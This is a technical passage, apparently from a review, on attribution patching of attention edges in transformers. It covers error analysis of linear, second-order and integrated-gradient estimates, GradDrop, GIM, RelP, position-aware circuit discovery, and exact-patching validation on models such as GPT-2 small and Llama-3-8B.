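In GPT-2, every head has its own keys and values. Many newer models save memory by having several heads share keys and values while keeping separate queries. Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3-8B each have 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Overwriting a shared key in the model therefore changes all four heads, whereas an attention edge belongs to only one of them.

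Gandikota and colleagues avoid this problem by recomputing one head's attention scores with the other run's keys while the remaining three heads keep the original keys. When they patched the image keys this way for eight selected heads, the answer changed as they predicted in 83.1% of cases.

The edge algorithm needs no extra step, because it fills separate tables for each query head and can look up the shared key or value as needed. The attribution patching score of a shared value is now the sum of its edge scores over all four heads as well as all destinations, and the same is true of the AtP* score of a shared key.

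## Errors of the linear estimate and ways to reduce them

Recomputing the patched head leaves an attention edge's score with error only from the later layers, because the gradient g_t approximates all their softmaxes, normalisation steps and MLPs with a single linear function.

### Where the error arises

In GPT-2 small, only an MLP, a normalisation step and the conversion to logits come after a head in the last layer, whereas a head in the first layer has eleven more layers after it. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature of M changes as a patch moves a head's output. The median fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. They conclude that the last few layers hardly need correcting. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend.

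The error also depends on the size of the change. If one edge moves the head's output a tenth as far as another edge does, in the same direction, its score is a tenth as large, but its leading error is a hundredth as large because that error is quadratic. Replacing a head's whole output usually changes it more than patching a single attention edge does, so errors measured on whole heads may overstate the errors for single edges.

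The metric M also adds some curvature. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, patched before their activation function, Zhang and Wang found an average error of 33% when M was a single logit, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for a log-probability, which includes a final softmax.

Scores for links into a head's key or query also have the saturation error, because Haklay and colleagues compute them with the plain gradient. In the example head with k_1 = (ln 98, ln 2), position 1 receives 98% of the attention. Suppose two earlier components each supply half of the key's first coordinate, and neither supplies any of it in the corrupted run. Patching both links and recomputing the softmax gives −3.233, but the plain gradient gives each link only −0.225. Recomputing the softmax for one link at a time gives −0.740 each. These two scores add up to −1.480, less than half of the joint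 effect, because either component alone keeps 83% of the attention on position 1.

Links into an MLP have a similar problem, since its activation function also has flat regions. Kramár and colleagues suggest estimating linearly how a link changes the activation function's input, then applying the function exactly. This takes no extra multiplications if each neuron is its own node, but it takes much more computation if a whole MLP is one node, as in Haklay and colleagues' graph.

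### A curved metric on the example head

The original example head, with output (2, 0.5) at position 3, shows what curvature after the head does to a score. Write z_1 and z_2 for the two coordinates of that output, and let

M = z_1 − z_2 + 0.25(z_1 − 2)²

The squared term represents the nonlinear steps of the later layers. The gradient at the clean output is still (1, −1), so every edge score stays the same. Patching v_1 to (0, 0) moves the output to (0, 0.5) and has a score of −2, but M falls only from 1.5 to 0.5, so the true effect is −1. Patching v_2 from (0, 2) to (0, 10) also has a score of −2, and its true effect is −2 because M is linear in the second coordinate. Two edges with equal scores can therefore have effects that differ by a factor of two.

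Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion corrects the first score. The second derivative in z_1 is 0.5 and the change is −2, so the term is ½ · 0.5 · 4 = +1, which raises the estimate from −2 to −1. Taking the gradient halfway along the patch, at (1, 0.5), also corrects it. The gradient there is (0.5, −1), and its dot product with the change (−2, 0) is −1.

Both corrections are exact here because M is quadratic. If we add 0.125(z_1 − 2)³ to M, the gradient and second derivatives at the clean output don't change, so the linear and second-order estimates are still −2 and −1. But the true effect becomes −2.

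| Metric | Linear | Second-order | Midpoint gradient | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| With the cubic term | −2 | −1 | −1.75 | −2 |

With the cubic term, the second-order correction turns a correct estimate into one that is off by half. For any cubic function, the midpoint gradient's error is a quarter of the second-order estimate's. Neither correction is certain to help in a real model, because M can level off or change direction between the two outputs.

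Tanyel and Ayvaz use the midpoint gradient in their theory of patching whole states and parts of states. Ranking edges with it takes a lot of compute, because each edge moves the head's output to a different place and so has its own midpoint. Computing the gradient at one midpoint takes a forward and a backward pass, or about as much compute as three forward passes, while patching the edge exactly takes one forward pass. A correction is therefore worth using on a large scale only if many edges can share the same passes.

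Kramár and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, and Edin and colleagues have tested corrections that share passes in this way. They scored single components, or links without separate token positions, but not attention edges.

### Cancelling routes and GradDrop

If a head's direct effect on M and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs, a small error in one can be large compared with their sum. Suppose the direct effect is +2 and the indirect effect is −1.9, for a total of +0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1.99, an error of about 5%, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

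Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, computes one estimate for each of the model's L layers, setting the gradient through that layer to zero in the backward pass, as if the layer's output could not change. It then sums the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1, because the estimate for the component's own layer is always zero.

Suppose the model in this example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 2, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The sum is 2.1, and dividing by 11 gives 0.19. This is nearly twice the true effect, but large enough for us to notice the head. The score is always positive, so it can't be used to tell whether the head supports or opposes the right answer.

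GradDrop takes L extra backward passes, or the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 if the program reuses intermediate results. With reuse, that is 6.5 passes for GPT-2 small and 16.5 for Llama-3-8B. On attention edges, only the gradient p_t would differ between passes, and the changes in the head's output would stay the same.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on components at separate token positions. On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit, because routes that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

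Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of their proposed method for edges. If two routes from a component cancel, the links that leave it have large scores of opposite sign, so the cancellation is visible without GradDrop. But every attention edge into a head's output at a given position affects M through both routes, so its score can still be close to zero. A search could then keep the links that leave the head and discard the attention edges that supply its information.

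### Integrated gradients and EAP-IG

Integrated gradients give the exact effect of patching a component if only that component moves between its clean and corrupted values, everything else upstream stays clean, and the gradients are averaged over enough points. Zhang and Wang use this version as a reference for accuracy. With 10 points and 1,024 heads, it takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, which they estimate at 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so this version of integrated gradients has no practical use for ranking heads.

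EAP-IG, which combines integrated gradients with edge attribution patching, moves all components together, so with S points it needs only S forward and backward passes, however many links there are. Zhang and Wang point out that the scores then measure each link's contribution along a joint path instead of the effect of patching it alone.

A model with two components shows the difference. Their outputs, x and y, are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If M = xy, the model needs both components to produce the answer. If M = x + y − xy, either one is enough. The table gives the scores for x, which are the same as those for y.

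| Metric | Exact patch of x | Gradient at the clean run | Path moving x alone | Path moving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| x + y − xy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Moving both components divides their joint effect of −1 equally between them. This gives a component that has a substitute a nonzero score, reflecting an effect that exact patching of it alone would miss. But it also halves the score of a component that the model cannot do without, so both kinds of component get the same score.

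To use EAP-IG on attention edges, a program could average the gradient p_t over the S runs and then fill the value, key and query tables once. The change inside the head would still come from patching a single vector, while the gradient would reflect a joint change in the rest of the model, so the score would not be the exact effect of either the single patch or the joint one.

Zhang and Wang compared EAP-IG with EAP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of methods for finding circuits. The benchmark's graph for GPT-2 small has 32,491 links, as many as Haklay and colleagues' graph has within one position, so each link has one score for all positions. Scoring the links on 100 examples took 4.9 seconds with EAP-IG and 1.6 seconds with EAP.

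The benchmark has two measures. The first is how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers when links are selected by signed score, so higher is better. It can exceed 1 because this selection favours links that support the right answer and leaves out those that oppose it. The second is how far the circuit's behaviour deviates from the full model's when links are selected by absolute score, so lower is better.

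EAP-IG improved recovery in all six settings that Zhang and Wang report. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, for example, recovery rose from 1.19 to 1.83. The deviation fell in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B but rose in all three Gemma-2-2B settings. EAP-IG is therefore better at finding links that raise performance, but not consistently better at reproducing what the model does.

### The second-order correction

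Zhang and Wang's own method adds the second-order term to the estimate. For a change δ in an activation, the corrected score is

δ·g + ½ δ·Hδ

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. The program never has to build H. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result, which gives Hδ directly. This takes two backward passes.

Dividing a large patch into K steps, and applying the formula from a new starting point each time, shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². In the cubic example above, one step gives an estimate of −1, two steps give −1.75 and five give −1.96, while the true effect is −2.

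Tests of the method mainly covered whole attention heads and single neurons. For heads, the reported error is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual tasks, the model completes a fact, and the corrupted prompt has a random token at the third position.

| Model and task | Linear | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
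|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |

On the Mary task in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the second-order approximation overshoots, as in the cubic example.

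The errors that remain after five steps are harder to explain. Both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet both still have errors near 41% on the Gemma-2-2B factual task. On the Mary task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 18.5% with 35 points, no better than with 10. More steps should reduce any error caused by curvature, so part of what remains may come from a difference between the patch the estimates describe and the one used as the reference.

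The linear estimate was much more accurate for typical heads than for the most important ones. Its median error over all heads in GPT-2 small was 5.1%, which one correction step reduced to 1.3%. Large errors can change which heads a researcher selects. On the Mary task, one head in the fifth layer had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest, but its linear estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The linear estimate identified 19 of the top 20 heads, and the corrected estimate identified all 20.

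To find unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the linear estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 for this ratio flagged 40% of the components tested, including 89% of those whose error exceeded 50%. However, only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the flagged components.

Whether this saves compute depends on how the program calculates the correction. Zhang and Wang write that it can correct all components at once with two backward passes, by multiplying H by all the changes together. For component i, however, this gives

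½ Σ_j δ_i·H_ij δ_j

which includes the interactions between i and every other component j. Their definition of the correction includes only the term with j = i. In the model with two components, the shared calculation gives −0.5 for both metrics, the same as EAP-IG, while the correction as they define it gives the exact effects, −1 and 0.

Isolating the term for one component requires a separate product with H, which takes more computation than patching that component exactly. Exact patching is also free of error, so it is the better choice for a short list of flagged components. Correcting 32,491 links on 100 examples in the reported 5.8 seconds is possible only with the shared calculation, but Zhang and Wang's benchmark results come from links corrected in isolation. In those results, the five-step version beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings. The exception was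 the Mary task in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had the best recovery and plain EAP had the smallest deviation.

Attention edges into the same head and destination can share products with H. Key and query edges from the same source move the head's output along the same line, so one product is enough for both. At the last position of the Mary sentence, this leaves 28 products for the 42 edges into each head, which would still take more compute than 42 exact patches. But the weighted mean of the values has only 64 coordinates in GPT-2 small, so 64 products are enough for a prompt of any length. With 1,024 tokens, each head's output at the last position has 3,072 incoming attention edges, and the second-order correction would take far less compute than patching them all.

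Exact patches of some components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang and Wang describe a related method, Guided-AP, that learns the systematic errors of attribution patching from a few exact measurements and corrects the remaining scores for those errors.

### Modified backward passes: GIM and RelP

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method by Edin and colleagues, keeps the EAP formula and still needs only one backward pass, but changes how that pass computes gradients. It flattens the softmax, holds the scale of each normalisation step constant, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

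Holding the normalisation scale constant addresses a form of self-repair. If a patch removes part of the residual stream, normalisation enlarges what is left, which hides some of the loss. Edin and colleagues want the score to reflect the loss before this compensation. An estimate of a single patch's effect, however, should include the compensation.

Suppose normalisation divides a vector by its length, and a patch shortens the stream from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0). The normalised vector stays at (1, 0). The ordinary gradient correctly predicts no change, but holding the scale fixed at 1 gives (0.8, 0). If the patch instead turns the stream to (0, 1), holding the scale constant gives the exact result, while the ordinary gradient predicts (1, 1). Kramár and colleagues conclude from a similar analysis that a constant scale helps when a patch greatly changes the stream's direction but not its length.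 A constant scale generally makes the estimate worse when the change is small compared with the whole stream, as it is for most single heads.

Edin and colleagues justify the halving with an attention score in which the query is 4X and the key is 5X. For X = 3, the score is 12 · 15 = 180. Replacing X with zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the full effect of X once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180. If X is replaced with 2, the score falls by 100, while the ordinary gradient predicts 120 and the halved one 60. In this example, halving helps only if the replacement is less than half the original value. A vector from a second prompt is often about as large as the clean one, so replacement by zero may not be representative of such patches.

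An attention edge changes only one of the value, key or query, so there is no double counting to correct inside the patched head. Applying GIM there would halve value scores that are already exact for the head. A program could instead apply GIM only in the later layers, where it would change g_t.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using links that were not separated by position. The tests covered the Mary task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Edin and colleagues report that GIM got the best results of any method on the benchmark's circuit-finding track.

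In Zhang and Wang's main comparison, GIM estimated the effects of single heads significantly less accurately than the ordinary gradient in 12 of 13 tests. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 18.1% to 54.7%. These results don't contradict the benchmark, because GIM aims to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together. But in Zhang and Wang's smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. They don't explain the difference. GIM may improve the estimates for typical heads but worsen them for the heads with the largest effects.

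In 2025, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules for dividing a network's output among its inputs. RelP multiplies these coefficients by the change in an activation. Zhang and Wang say that RelP finds more faithful circuits, but they leave it out of their accuracy comparison because it scores components of a different size.

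The choice of propagation rules affects which routes a score includes. Edin and colleagues object that an earlier set of rules for transformers, which holds attention weights constant during the backward pass, can discard crucial information. Under these rules, an attention edge in the Mary task that affects the answer only through the name movers' queries would score zero, even if the patched head were recomputed exactly.

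## Building and testing circuits from the edge scores

A circuit is a set of edges, but each edge score estimates the effect of corrupting only one edge. Haklay and colleagues build circuits from edges with large scores, keeping the scores for different token positions separate. They then corrupt everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still gives the same answers.

### Cancellation and overestimation across positions

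Adding up a link's scores over positions can hide an important link, because positive and negative scores cancel. It can also rank a link too high because of slight effects at many positions, which Haklay and colleagues call overestimation. On the Mary sentence, a link with an effect of 0.2 at each of the 14 positions totals 2.8 and outranks a link with an effect of 2 at a single position and none elsewhere.

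They measured cancellation and overestimation with EAP scores for the Mary task in GPT-2 small. The reference ranks links by the sum of their absolute scores. To measure cancellation, they compared it with a ranking by signed sums, and to measure overestimation, with a ranking by the largest absolute score at any position. The controls compare rankings that differ only in the sample of prompts. The table gives the share of top-ranked links on which two rankings disagree.

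| Links compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

GPT-2 small has 32,491 links when positions are not separated, so the top 1% contains about 325. Changing the method replaces 56 or 57 of these links, while changing the sample of prompts replaces 12 or 13.

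The comparison shows that the ranking depends heavily on how the scores are combined, but not which ranking is closest to the exact effects. If a circuit has to keep or drop a link at all positions together, the signed sum is the correct first-order score, because it estimates the effect of corrupting the link everywhere at once. A link with effects of +2 and −2 can then be removed without changing M. But the two effects may belong to different steps of the computation, and a search can find them only if each position is scored separately. Separate scores also account for circuit size, since including the link with 14 slight effects takes 14 edges, while the link with one large effect needs only one.

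### Growing the circuit back from the output

Many of the highest-scoring edges may not lie on any path from the prompt to the answer. Haklay and colleagues therefore adapt a greedy algorithm that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov published in 2024. The circuit starts with only the logits node at the final position. At each step, the algorithm adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit, along with the node where that edge starts. After a chosen number of steps, it removes every node that has no path from an embedding, together with that node's edges.

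Suppose two heads, A and B, write to the stream at position 14 of the Mary sentence. Most of B's influence on the answer goes through later components, along links that each score below 0.4. The other scores are:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Head A at 14 to the logits | −1.8 |
| Value edge of head A from 2 to 14 | −1.5 |
| MLP at 2 to the value input of head A at 2 | −0.9 |
| Embedding at 2 to the MLP at 2 | −0.7 |
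| Head B at 14 to the logits | −0.4 |
| Value edge of head B from 4 to 14 | −1.6 |

The algorithm adds the edges in the order of the table. It cannot add B's value edge until B is in the circuit, so this edge comes last, although it has the second-highest absolute score. If the algorithm stops after five steps, B has no path from an embedding, so the final pruning step removes B and leaves four edges. Weak edges near the output can therefore keep strong edges out of a small circuit.

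The plain gradient scores the links into a saturated head's key too low, so they can have the same effect. The algorithm may then add the key edge and later remove it, unless a link into the head's value connects the same node to an embedding.

This procedure can delete a query edge even if its score is high. In the equations of Haklay and colleagues, a query edge from position 1 to position 14 starts at the head's node at position 1, although the head computes the query at position 14. Both versions of the Mary sentence begin with "When", so every link into the node at position 1 scores zero. The algorithm will not add any of these links while edges with nonzero scores remain. The node therefore has no path from an embedding, and the final step deletes it together with the query edge. Haklay and colleagues' code may treat this case differently.

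### Combining scores from prompts of different lengths

Finding one circuit for a whole task requires averaging each edge's score over many prompts. This is simple for Greater-Than, where every prompt has 12 tokens in the same arrangement. In other tasks, the same position can hold different kinds of words in different prompts. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) met this problem in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, before Haklay and colleagues published their method. They used a positional version of EAP on Mamba, a recurrent language model, and had to limit a separate patching test to the three templates whose names share the same positions. They suggested replacing positions with labels based on meaning.

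Haklay and colleagues do this with schemas. A schema divides every prompt for a task into the same labelled spans, in the same order. Their handwritten schema for the Mary task has nine spans. "Mary", each "John", "to the store," and "gave a drink" are each one span. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of all the token-level edges it covers, averaged over the prompts. Adding the edge to the circuit adds all these token-level edges.

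This sum keeps the signs, so effects can still cancel within a span or between prompts. Overestimation can also return. The span "to the store," has four tokens and "gave a drink" has three, so one value edge between them covers 12 token-level edges. Together, 12 small effects could outrank a large effect between two single words.

The Greater-Than results suggest how much the division matters. The handwritten schema puts the first two digits of the starting year and the last two in separate spans. Haklay and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a schema, and it put all four digits in one span. The resulting circuits were less faithful to the full model at small sizes but more faithful at larger ones. When the researchers also marked the tokens the model's output was most sensitive to, Claude separated the digits, and the circuits did about as well as those from the handwritten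 schema.

### The faithfulness tests

Haklay and colleagues tested the Mary task on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, Greater-Than on GPT-2 small, and WinoBias on Llama-3-8B. They could not use Llama-3-8B for Greater-Than because it splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, whereas the prompt ends after the first two digits of a year.

Each task has 500 prompts for finding circuits and another 500 for testing them. The Mary and Greater-Than prompts include only those that the model answers correctly. When the right name comes first in a Mary prompt, GPT-2 small answers correctly 92.5% of the time and Llama-3-8B 71.7%. The WinoBias prompts include only those on which the model gives the stereotyped answer, which make up 64.8% of the main set.

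Each test runs the model with every edge outside the circuit set to its corrupted value, or to its mean value for WinoBias. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's value of M divided by the full model's. For Greater-Than, M is the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token.

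Soft and hard faithfulness can disagree. Suppose the full model's logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than its logit for "John". If the difference in the circuit is only 0.1, soft faithfulness is about 0.03, but the example is still a success under hard faithfulness as long as "Mary" is the top token. If the circuit keeps the whole difference of 3 but gives "the" a higher logit than either name, soft faithfulness is 1, but the example is a failure under hard faithfulness. Haklay and colleagues regard the hard measure as closer to the model's behaviour.

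On all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits built from position-blind EAP scores. Haklay and colleagues describe the size difference on Greater-Than as orders of magnitude. They plot faithfulness against circuit size but do not tabulate the values. Separating positions mattered much more than the choice of schema. On the Mary task in Llama-3-8B, circuits from every schema did better than position-blind ones, and the schemas did not differ significantly from each other.

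Part of this difference arises because position-blind circuits have to include each link at every position, so a circuit of 1,000 links has 12,000 edges on a Greater-Than prompt. If each link matters at only one position, dropping the other copies makes the circuit 12 times smaller without changing the ranking of links. This helps anyone who wants a compact explanation, but it does not show that the scores are more accurate.

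The WinoBias curves fell steeply before they rose. The full model's M is negative on these prompts, so soft faithfulness is negative whenever the circuit ranks the right profession above the stereotyped one. Circuits of moderate size often gave the right answer, even though the full model gets all of these prompts wrong. Larger circuits returned to the stereotyped answer. The pattern was stronger in position-aware circuits. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components affect both answers, but leave analyzing them to later work. The search adds edges by absolute score, whether they support or oppose the stereotype, so a circuit can contain many of the model's important edges and still have the wrong balance between the two kinds.

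### Testing attention edges separately

Haklay and colleagues do not compare any single edge's score with the exact effect of patching that edge. Their faithfulness tests corrupt many edges at once, and the results depend more on the overall ranking than on the size of any score. A circuit can be faithful even if the estimates for its edges are off by a factor of two. Including a useless edge makes the circuit larger but need not make it less faithful. The test prompts also come from the same templates as those used to find the circuit, so the tests do not show whether a circuit works on prompts with other wordings.

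The closest test of individual edge scores is Kramár and colleagues' comparison of AtP* with exact patching, but it does not cover keys patched for one destination or single-score query edges.

The faithfulness curves also do not isolate the benefit of scoring attention edges, because the position-aware method differs from EAP both in scoring these edges and in separating ordinary links by position. On Greater-Than, the graph has 33,696 attention edges, or 8% of the total, so a circuit with fewer than 33,696 edges must leave some of them out. Information about the starting year can reach the last position only through suitable attention edges, so a faithful circuit of that size is evidence that the scores find useful ones. But Haklay and colleagues report no circuits in which they ranked attention edges by the plain gradient or by attention weight, so their results do not show how much recomputing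 the softmax contributes.

A researcher could test this by changing only how the program scores attention edges and keeping the schema, the search and the scores of ordinary links the same. Scoring the edges would require no new forward or backward passes, because only the key and query scores differ between the plain gradient and the recomputed version.

Individual scores can be checked by exact patching on a sample of edges. GPT-2 small has 45,360 attention edges on the Mary sentence, so patching them all would take 45,360 forward passes for that one prompt. Patching 1,000 edges on each of 20 prompts would take 20,000 passes.

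### Exact interventions on attention links

Exact interventions are practical when researchers have a short list of candidate links. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested 38 candidates in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which they had trained to track a changing state. The prompt gives a starting state and a series of moves, and the model writes the state after each move. Each state has a visible part, which does not depend on the order of the moves, and a hidden bit, which does. The task has two sets of rules, Q8 and D8, named after two mathematical groups with eight elements.

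The researchers flipped the hidden bit in the model's layer 12 representation at the current-state token, without changing the token itself. The model then usually applied the next move to the edited state. Its prediction of the next hidden bit agreed with the edited state in 80% of Q8 cases and 91% of D8 cases, compared with about 2% after edits of the same rank in random directions.

Shih and colleagues masked one candidate at a time to find out which links carry the edited bit forward. Of the 38 candidates, 32 were attention edges and the other six were groups of weights from the additional training. They measured the share of predictions that followed the edited state minus the share that followed the original one.

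In Q8, masking one attention edge in layer 22 reduced this difference by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035. The edge leads from the hidden bit of the current state to the position where the model predicts the next one. Masking any other candidate edge reduced the difference by at most 15%. Masking an edge from the visible part to the same destination had almost no effect, and restoring the original edge's contribution brought back the full difference. A second set of prompts confirmed the result.

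In D8, the same edge removed only 24%. Shih and colleagues therefore selected four edges using the initial scan and two sets of prompts, then tested them on eight new sets. Masking all four removed an average of 68.7% of the difference across the ten sets. The table gives averages for the eight new sets. Its last column shows how much the joint effect falls when the edge is left out of the group.

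| Edge masked | Reduction when masked alone | Fall in joint effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, from the hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, from the move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, from the hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, from the hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| All four | 0.532 | – |

The separate effects add up to 0.472, which is less than the joint effect of 0.532. The layer-23 edge has the smallest effect of the four when masked alone, but leaving it out of the group reduces the joint effect more than leaving out any other edge except the one in layer 22. A perfectly accurate single-edge score would still rank it last. A greedy search based on such scores can therefore miss edges that matter mainly in combination, and a better gradient estimate would not fix this.

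A search can take combinations into account by measuring the effect of each addition to the current circuit. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did this for whole layers of a 48-layer Mamba model on a version of the Mary task with three names. They removed each layer's ability to pass information specific to the original prompt between tokens. They then restored the layer that improved accuracy most, and repeated this until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, while layer 0 was absent from 82% of them. Each step has to test every remaining layer, which is practical for 48 layers but not for hundreds of thousands of edges.

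Shih and colleagues did not compute gradient scores for their edges. They also identify each edge by its layer and positions, not by head, so their edges are coarser than those of Haklay and colleagues. Masking is a different intervention from patching as well. If the mask acts before the softmax, it is equivalent to lowering one attention score without limit. In the closed form for a key patch, e^δ then becomes zero, and the weighted mean of the head's values changes by

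o_t* − o_t = −[a / (1 − a)] · (v_t' − o_t)

In the example head, masking position 1 splits the attention equally between the other two positions. The output changes from (2, 0.5) to (0, 1), which gives a score of −2.5. Summing these scores over all the heads in a layer would give an estimate to compare with the measured effect of masking.

Gandikota and colleagues ran exact patches on each of Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,152 heads separately, using 200 pairs of runs, and ranked the heads by effect. They used 100 more pairs to decide how many of the top heads to patch together, and tested these groups on another 500. They designed the pairs so that the model's answer would show what kind of information the patch had carried.

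Patching the queries of eight heads at the word that names the shape transferred the other run's question, so that in 81.0% of cases the model gave the letter inside the shape named in that question. In 95.0% of cases, patching the image keys as well instead transferred the location that the other run had selected. The answer therefore depended on whether the queries and keys changed together, as the cross term in an attention score would suggest.

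The 16 heads used for the value patches at the last token carry the selected location from the word for the shape to that token. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads from the same layers. To test whether these heads alone could carry a changed location, they patched the location at the word for the shape in one run, then let only the 16 heads read values from that word in an otherwise unedited run. The answer changed as predicted in 89.0% of cases.

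The group results show which route the information takes, but not whether the estimates for individual edges are accurate. The search for these 16 heads comes closer to testing this, because it patched each head's values from all previous tokens together. Adding up a head's value edge scores at the last token gives the gradient estimate of the same patch. Comparing that estimate with the patch's actual effect for every head would show how much error comes from the later layers, though it would not test the key and query scores.

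### How many attention links a task needs

The number of attention links in a circuit also depends on how the model was trained. Draye and colleagues' sparse training left 0.22% of the key–query pairs active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. The prediction loss of OLMo-7B rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In a preliminary test with longer prompts, a one-billion-parameter Llama model with about 0.4% of its pairs active found information about as well as an ordinary version.

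Draye and colleagues then compared circuits in the original and sparse models. They ranked heads and key–query pairs by the effect of patching them, froze all but the highest-ranked at zero or at their mean values, and counted how many the model needed to preserve 90% of the logit difference. They tested GPT-2 on the Mary and Greater-Than tasks, and OLMo-7B on a longer version of the Mary task and on completing Python docstrings. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer key–query pairs. On a prompt to copy a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9.

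A model can therefore perform these tasks with far fewer attention links than ordinary models use. But the training changes how the model does the task, so the original models' circuits may not be equally small. On the Mary and Greater-Than tasks, about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2. Draye and colleagues also compared the active key–query pairs in each sparse head with the pairs that received the most attention in the corresponding original head. Only 5–10% were the same, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The original GPT-2 also puts a large share of its attention on the first token in later layers, whereas the sparse version puts almost none there from layer 5 onwards.

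A long list of attention edges for the original GPT-2 could thus be correct even if the sparse version needs only a few. The sparse model would be more useful for checking the estimates. The Mary sentence has 15,120 key–query pairs in GPT-2 small. If 0.22% of them were active, as on the texts that Draye and colleagues used to measure sparsity, only about 33 value edges could have an effect, and a researcher could measure each effect exactly by patching. Key and query edges would need a different formula, because changing a key or query in the sparse model can also switch a pair on or off.
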